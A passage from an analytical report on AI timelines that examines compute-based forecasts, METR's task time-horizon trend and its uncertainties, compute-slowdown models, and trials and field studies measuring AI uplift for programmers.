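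Part of the width comes from uncertainty about the horizon. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that using a task's full length as the horizon overestimates the training compute, because language models do most of their learning on next-word prediction, where the horizon is a single token, and need longer examples only in later stages. That favours Cotra's lower-compute anchors. Astral Codex Ten instead concludes that the shortest horizon is ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which describes how a model gets feedback in training, with the length of the tasks it can do afterwards.

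### The fixed growth rate

The most consequential mistake in the biological anchors report was in its estimate of algorithmic progress, which critics mostly ignored. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. She lowered this to around 1.3x because nobody could yet optimise directly for a transformative task. The usual estimate for language models is now about 3x. Over ten years, 1.3x a year gives a 14-fold gain and 3x gives a 59,000-fold gain, so the error is larger than the three orders of magnitude in the table above.

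Cotra had said that she had done very little research on this input. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, criticised her for treating such rates as single fixed values, which made the model overconfident. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model's results can depend mainly on one or two parameters.

Davidson addresses the objection by making growth in his model depend on spending and automation. This is an improvement, but it replaces one uncertain number with several, including how fast research gets harder and how much AI helps. Epoch AI kept the simple extrapolation and warned that it can overstate the chance of very late dates. It can also understate that chance if spending hits a limit before compute reaches the threshold.

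### The models in December 2026

Reruns with newer inputs give about 2030. Crox made two changes to Davidson's model and reported each one separately:

| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12x a year, not 2.5x | late 2034 |
| Threshold lowered from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

After allowing for slower growth in compute and for other scenarios, Crox settled on a mean of 2030. The table shows that better growth data alone moved the date to 2034. The rest of the shift came from lowering the threshold 5,000-fold, based on a guess. Astral Codex Ten is therefore wrong to present the new estimate as the old model with corrected growth rates.

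Crox guessed that the best AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research and development tasks, but admits that this figure is hard to ground in data. Davidson had put the gap between 1% and 100% automation at six orders of magnitude of effective compute, which leaves a little over five from 2.5%. Since the 2024 models used 10²⁷ effective FLOP, the threshold for full automation is 2 × 10³². With a starting figure of 10% and a narrower gap, full automation arrives by the end of 2026, which is clearly not happening. With 1%, a wider gap and much slower growth in effective compute, it arrives around 2036.

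This method now starts from what AI can already do, rather than from the brain, and estimates how much more AI must improve. Researchers can therefore check and revise it. But the threshold was partly fitted to the impression that AI was already useful for research, so the reruns' agreement on a date around 2030 is weaker evidence than it looks.

If algorithms improved 3x a year between 2020 and 2022, Fable 5.2's effective compute is about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. This exceeds Cotra's lifetime anchor, yet the world economy is not growing at 30% a year. If effective compute grows 7.5x a year, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium-horizon anchor in 2032 and the long-horizon anchor in 2036.

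Sarma and colleagues find that compute-based models now generally centre on the 2030s, and call for independent stress tests like those used in climate modelling. These dates are probably too late for coding, because transformative growth and full economic automation require robots, factories and much else that an Automated Coder does not. In Crox's version, AI automates research one to two years before it automates the rest of the economy. None of these models has a separate threshold for coding.

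## Task-length tests and the time-horizon trend

Forecasters who want a date for the Automated Coder often start from tests of software work instead of a compute threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons in hours of human expert work, not hours the AI spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

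### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, the person or AI fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour one, they speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. The method has four steps:

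1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. The team collected over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours, and estimated the length of 21 tasks that it had not timed.
2. Each AI attempts every task about eight times, with tools that let it run code. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, the AI has to reach a threshold set by human performance.
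3. For each AI, the team fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve is:

p = σ(k × log₂(h/t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index. The slope k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

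Suppose an AI gets these results:

| Task length | Success rate | Odds of success | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 hour | 77% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 23% | 0.3 | −1.2 |

The last column falls by 1.2 each time the length quadruples. Quadrupling is two doublings, so k is 0.6. The column reaches zero at four hours, which is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. Reaching that value takes 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 halvings of the task length, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. Real results don't fall on a straight line, so a program searches for the h and k that best fit all the attempts.

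A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and its revisions

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% interval 166 to 240 days). They also read a sample of failed attempts and found that newer models recovered better from mistakes. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures.

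o3 was well above the line, which suggested that growth had sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, supports this. It expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models since 2023, the doubling time came out at 131 days (4.3 months), compared with 165 days on the old tasks. For models since 2024 it was 89 days. Over the whole period since 2019, it was still 196 days (6.5 months).

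Some of the apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
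| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | beyond the test's reliable range |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in 37 months, or once every 4.6 months.

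By then the test was running out of hard tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged the model roughly on trend, but still unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

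In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week of work, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, whereas the original seven-month doubling time implied a little over threefold.

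### Weaker results on judgement

In the same update, METR tested models on work that a program can't grade. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

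Models are improving on the design task, though. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Those two ratings don't give a doubling time, and METR has few tasks of this type. Some evidence supports extending the 3.6-month trend to longer coding tasks, but the Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, and nobody has a comparable trend line for that.

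### Extrapolating to a month and a year

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026. A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000, so reaching a month takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings and reaching a year takes 7.0. For 80% reliability, the table starts from a fifth of that horizon, 3.2 hours, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter.

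| Doubling time | One month, 50% | One month, 80% | One year, 50% | One year, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | April 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4.3 months | June 2027 | April 2028 | October 2028 | August 2029 |
| 6.5 months | February 2028 | May 2029 | January 2030 | April 2031 |

The original paper used the same kind of extrapolation to put a one-month horizon at 50% reliability between mid-2028 and mid-2031. All three rows now give an earlier date. The trend in the first row also implies a horizon of 42 hours in September 2026, close to the work-week that METR's update found for GPT-6 Astra. This check is rough because the two figures come from different task sets.

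Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds 8 months at the fastest rate and 15 at the slowest. The two horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so the delay comes entirely from the 80% horizon's lower starting point. That starting point may still be too high. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's report on GPT-5 for horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and about one hour, a ratio of 14. With a ratio of 14, the 80% dates in the table would be five months later at the fastest rate and ten months later at the slowest.

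The success rate an AI needs depends on the consequences of failure. If automatic tests catch bad code, a company can run an AI several times and keep the attempt that works, so a 50% success rate may be enough. An error in a long research project, however, may go unnoticed for weeks. Even 80% is low for an AI that has to replace a company's engineers, but METR can't measure a 99% time horizon accurately because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

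### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Horizon estimates for the best models depend on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that most of the progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. In early 2026, by Cotra's count, the set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

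In the worked example, if the AI had succeeded in 33% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks rather than 23%, its 50% horizon would have risen from 4 hours to about 5.1. Solving one more task out of ten could make that difference. The 80% horizon would have barely changed, because it depends mostly on shorter tasks, which are more numerous. This is a reason to trust the 80% figures more, even though the 50% figures get most of the attention.

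Eight attempts at one task give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases an AI either passed all of its attempts at a task or failed all of them. If the attempts had been independent, the expected share would have been about 60%.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November update are also estimates. Measured times leave out people who failed, and in the original study only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

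*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope.

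If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the human completion times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks. Recent models' time horizons would then be underestimated, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

Even large errors in the estimated time horizon are tolerable when forecasting a date. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by a little over four months at the current pace. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months. Changing the assumed doubling time from 3.6 to 6.5 months delays the forecast date for a one-year horizon by 20 months at 50% reliability and 27 months at 80%.

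### Clean tasks and outside contractors

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. Most jobs are messier. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar rate on both. In later work, METR found that success rates were substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

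Time horizons depend as much on which people are timed as on which tasks are chosen. The people METR timed were new to the code, as a new hire or freelancer would be. On a few real issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI's results on these issues matched what its time horizon predicted when METR used the contractors' times, but fell short when METR used the maintainers' times.

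Engineers at AI companies, like the maintainers, know the code they work on. If the same ratio held for all of METR's tasks, a 16-hour horizon would equal one to three hours of work for someone who knows the code. Reaching tasks that take that person 16 hours would require another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the current pace. Measurements inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's.

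A gap like this delays a forecast by a fixed number of months if the horizon on messier tasks grows at the same rate. If it grows more slowly, the delay keeps increasing. The original study found no sign of slower growth on messy tasks but could not rule it out for the full range of software engineering work. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though the horizons differed widely in length. In video understanding, however, the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI, so a time horizon means little there.

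### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs solved it, and allowed the relation between difficulty and human time to curve. Their model predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did on all 12 measures.

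Task difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do a three-minute task therefore needs little further improvement to do most 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder.

Nguyen and Fithian accept that measured horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled the results, they got almost exactly METR's original chart. So the chart seems to be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where it is a poor measure of the length of task an AI can do.

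The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours. To predict when AI will do month-long tasks, which take about 167 hours, a forecaster has to assume that the line relating difficulty to human completion time stays straight up to that length, and nothing in the data supports this. The line could flatten again, in which case AI would go from week-long to month-long tasks quickly, or it could get steeper. It will be hard to tell which as long as the human times for long tasks are guesses.

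The ECI's scale has the same problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so nobody can establish whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. That is right about capability in general, but the forecast can still be useful. A company deciding whether to replace its engineers cares about particular tasks, and the date when AI can do them doesn't depend on how a capability scale is spaced.

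### Is growth faster than exponential?

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Some forecasters expect the line to curve upwards, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Their main argument is that an AI able to do everything a human expert can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite.

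Cotra gives a reason this might begin soon. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, since each step depends on the one before. A month of work is easier to split, and a project that takes several years almost always consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might act as managers, hand out the pieces and keep a project of any size going. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, which would grow much more slowly than the hours one person would need.

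A small change in the assumption has large effects later on. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times add up to 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite three years after the start. Starting from April 2026:

| Milestone at 50% reliability | Constant 3.6-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
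| One month | 12 months | 11 months |
| One year | 25 months | 19 months |
| Infinite | never | 36 months |

The two curves reach a one-month horizon about a month apart, a gap much smaller than the error in measuring any single model, so present data can't show which curve is right. The choice between them matters a great deal only for forecasts that require very long horizons, which is why the AI Futures Model is so sensitive to it.

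The record so far gives the upward curve limited support. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. If it had kept shortening at that rate, the doubling time would be below 100 days by now. METR's latest figure is about 110 days, and its January estimate for models since 2024 was 89. This looks more like one speed-up around 2024, perhaps from reinforcement learning, than continuous acceleration, although the change of tasks makes the comparison uncertain.

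One steep version has already failed. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model that year would do eight times better. None did, and Claude Opus 4.6 was still at about one hour in February 2026. A curve that bends upwards more gently would still fit the data.

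### What a compute slowdown would do

Growth could also slow if companies can't keep expanding their compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive how much this would affect the time horizon. Their model starts from two relations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is an unknown function that maps effective compute to the time horizon. E is the compute a company uses for experiments. In the second relation, efficiency improves faster with more experiments, and a positive β means each further percentage gain is harder to find.

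Dividing the second relation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For this rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ. Efficiency therefore settles at a growth rate λ/β times that of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the research budget, both grow at the same rate as total research compute, and the result is:

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

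The growth rates here are logarithmic, and ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon and effective compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant over that period. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of effective compute also halves that of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89. If compute grows 4x a year, the horizon grows 3.4x a year and doubles every 6.8 months, close to the original trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

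The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI is projected to reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI starts further from a one-month horizon at that reliability, so more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slower compute growth.

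They checked their model on two published model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which methods stay the same while compute varies. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. With a single slope for both families, a linear fit explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced size and data. The largest models fell slightly below the line, which suggests that extra compute may bring smaller and smaller gains. When the team allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They describe the evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive, and most of the horizons in this check were inferred from other benchmarks.

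The most disputable assumption is that experiments, rather than researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out automated researchers speeding up progress without more compute. Adding human researchers makes little difference. If compute growth halves while the number of staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Millions of AI researchers would make a larger difference, so the forecast applies only until AI itself starts to drive algorithmic progress.

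Recent growth doesn't fit the fixed ratio well. Horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's compute grows about fourfold. On a log scale, the horizon is growing 1.7 times as fast as compute, nearly double the 0.89 that the estimates imply. Better methods must have raised the return on compute, which the model doesn't account for. If those gains came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, the ratio could fall back to its earlier level.

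The faster pace also makes the seven-year delay out of date. Suppose the growth rate of compute halves in April 2028, and the horizon's growth rate halves with it. If the horizon doubles every 6.5 months until then, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 80% reliability from May 2029 to June 2030, and a one-year horizon from 2031 to 2034. If it doubles every 3.6 months, AI reaches the one-month horizon in December 2027, before the slowdown begins, and the one-year horizon is delayed by only nine months.

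## Controlled trials of AI help for programmers

Uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies people's output. Researchers measure it on real work, whereas they measure time horizons on test tasks that AI does alone. Uplift therefore reflects vague instructions, old code and the hours people spend fixing AI's mistakes. If a job takes T₀ hours without AI and T₁ hours with it, the uplift is T₀/T₁, so a tool that cuts the time by 20% gives an uplift of 1/0.8 = 1.25x.

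Forecasters also find it easier to guess the uplift once AI can do all of a company's coding than the time horizon this would take, which could be a month, ten years or more. Guesses for that uplift run from about 20x to 32x, a difference of less than one doubling if the part above 1x grows exponentially. Today's uplift is harder to estimate. Estimates for the months around the start of 2026 range from 1.04x to 3x, depending on the people studied and the method.

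### METR's trial in early 2025

Earlier trials had found speedups of 21% to 56%, but on artificial tasks such as building a very basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 programmers did their ordinary work on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). They had worked on those projects for five years on average.

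The programmers listed bugs to fix and features to add, 246 tasks in all, averaging two hours each. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use it. Setting the task list in advance matters because AI can raise the number of finished tasks without any real gain, for instance if people start splitting one job into three. When they were allowed AI, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

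Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the programmers' own predictions, and the analysis corrected for this. Almost everyone had expected the opposite result:

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
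| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measurement | +19% | 0.84x |

The programmers' predictions of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the real times (about 0.6), but the programmers were wrong about the effect of AI, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

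Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers knew them. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task a programmer knew best. They warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, and expected more reliable AI to do better even in their own setting. The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and is now a historical figure.

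### The follow-up and the programmers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports results for ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together did over 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
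| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals include zero, so the measurements alone can't support the judgement in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) that the newer models cause "material acceleration". That judgement is also based on conversations with the programmers and on the likely direction of the trial's bias.

The bias arose because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Another didn't complete any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people pickier.

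If a programmer withholds even one task from a trial, the trial can miss most of AI's effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the work from 38 hours to 19.1, an uplift of 2x. If the programmer withholds the long task, the measured uplift is 18/17.1, or 1.05x.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, but the trial can't show how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches about 20% by giving more weight to the kinds of people and tasks that the trial probably missed, using assumptions chosen to favour a high estimate. This reweighting works only if the missing tasks resemble some of those that remained, so it can't detect a tenfold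 gain on a kind of task that nobody submitted.

A second problem is that some programmers now run several AI agents at once, or do something else while an agent works, so they can't say how long any one task took.

METR is therefore changing the design, though each option has a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to accept random assignment. Setting the tasks in advance would stop people from withholding any, but it would bring back the artificial tasks that the 2025 trial was meant to avoid. METR could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more AI enthusiasts would refuse to take part, and the results would be noisier.

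### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys are cheaper than controlled trials and give much higher estimates. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked about the value of their work in three ways, and the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x.

Both kinds of answer could be honest and accurate, because people change what they work on when some tasks become faster. METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, and the engineer keeps the same schedule and writes eight a day instead of four.

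- The old day's work, four of each, now takes 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.33x.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 1.5x.
- If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, an uplift of 1.41x.

The gap between the three figures widens as AI improves. If pull requests had taken five hours each and AI cut that to one, the figures would be 1.67x, 3x and 2.24x. Counting the hours AI saved on today's tasks gives the highest figure, partly because many of those tasks weren't worth doing before. This may also inflate answers in AI companies' staff surveys, such as Anthropic's. Forecasting AI progress requires the figure for value.

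Misjudgement probably explains some of the high answers too. The survey's respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10x or more. METR could check the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The survey may also have attracted enthusiasts, the reverse of the trial's problem, since only around 2% of the people contacted by email responded.

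### One company that tried to double its output

Field studies use records of work that people did anyway, so nobody has to give up AI. Their results are hard to compare because the studies measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or closely related concepts across the literature, and a typical study uses five of them.

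*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 programmers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active programmer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement.

AI may not have caused all of that rise. The early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect. The team instead compared each programmer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. If an adopter's output rises by 60% and those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated uplift is 1.6/1.1, or about 1.45x.

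The study's main estimate is 1.46x. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give about 1.14x and 1.18x. The researchers think these estimates are too low because they attribute too much of the 2026 rise to general changes over time rather than to AI. They also consider the company close to a best case, since it set no limit on AI spending and had plenty of new code. Gains were 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits METR's poor result on mature projects.

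As the number of pull requests grew, their median size also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share that programmers later reversed didn't increase. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The reversal rate can miss bugs that take months to appear, so some problems may show up later.

### Why 180% more activity became 30% more releases

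In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a programmer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They compared the two over the following 30 weeks. The table gives the gains in weeks 21 to 30. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version published for people to use.

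| Output | Autocomplete | Agents a person supervises | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3x |

The 180% figure is the rise in commits. Demirer and colleagues explain the much smaller rise in releases by the work that comes after writing code. Someone has to fit the changes together, review them and decide whether the product is ready, and more code doesn't replace that effort. In their model, if one stage's output grows by a factor G, the next stage's output grows by:

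G_next = [θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ depends on how easily that output can replace human effort at the next stage. The autocomplete data fit best with θ = 0.75 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each later stage gives 1.54x for files, 1.30x for commits, 1.19x for pull requests, 1.13x for projects and 1.09x for releases, which is close to the measured 10% increase in releases.

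If AI wrote unlimited code instantly, G^−3 would be zero and the first step would give 0.25^(−1/3) = 1.59x. After the remaining four steps, releases would rise by only about 9%. On these numbers, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain possible from faster typing, and further gains have to come from AI helping with the later stages. Agents do help there, and their effects on commits and pull requests were generally larger than the model predicts from lines of code alone. An Automated Coder would remove most of the human stages, so the 9% limit wouldn't apply to it. Uplift could therefore rise slowly for years and then quickly as AI approaches an Automated Coder, so extrapolating from the early part is risky.

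The formula is a simplification with two numbers fitted to five data points, but other evidence also suggests a bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found across 718 firms that coding gains from agents only partly translated into more software output, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. New iPhone apps rose from at most 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow. The apps may have been poor, or people may just have limited time to find and try them.

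The 30% estimate is uncertain. It doesn't include any effect from agents working alone, which can't publish releases themselves, and it excludes most of the programmers because they had made no releases before adopting AI. The study also doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, which is much of what an AI company's engineers write.

Identifying who uses AI is another weak point. Demirer and colleagues dated the adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by when a programmer first saved a settings file for it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such indirect signs miss some users and count some non-users. People also tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if busy periods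 explain all of that rise, most of the 109% rise for supervised agents remains.

### Better models or more practice?

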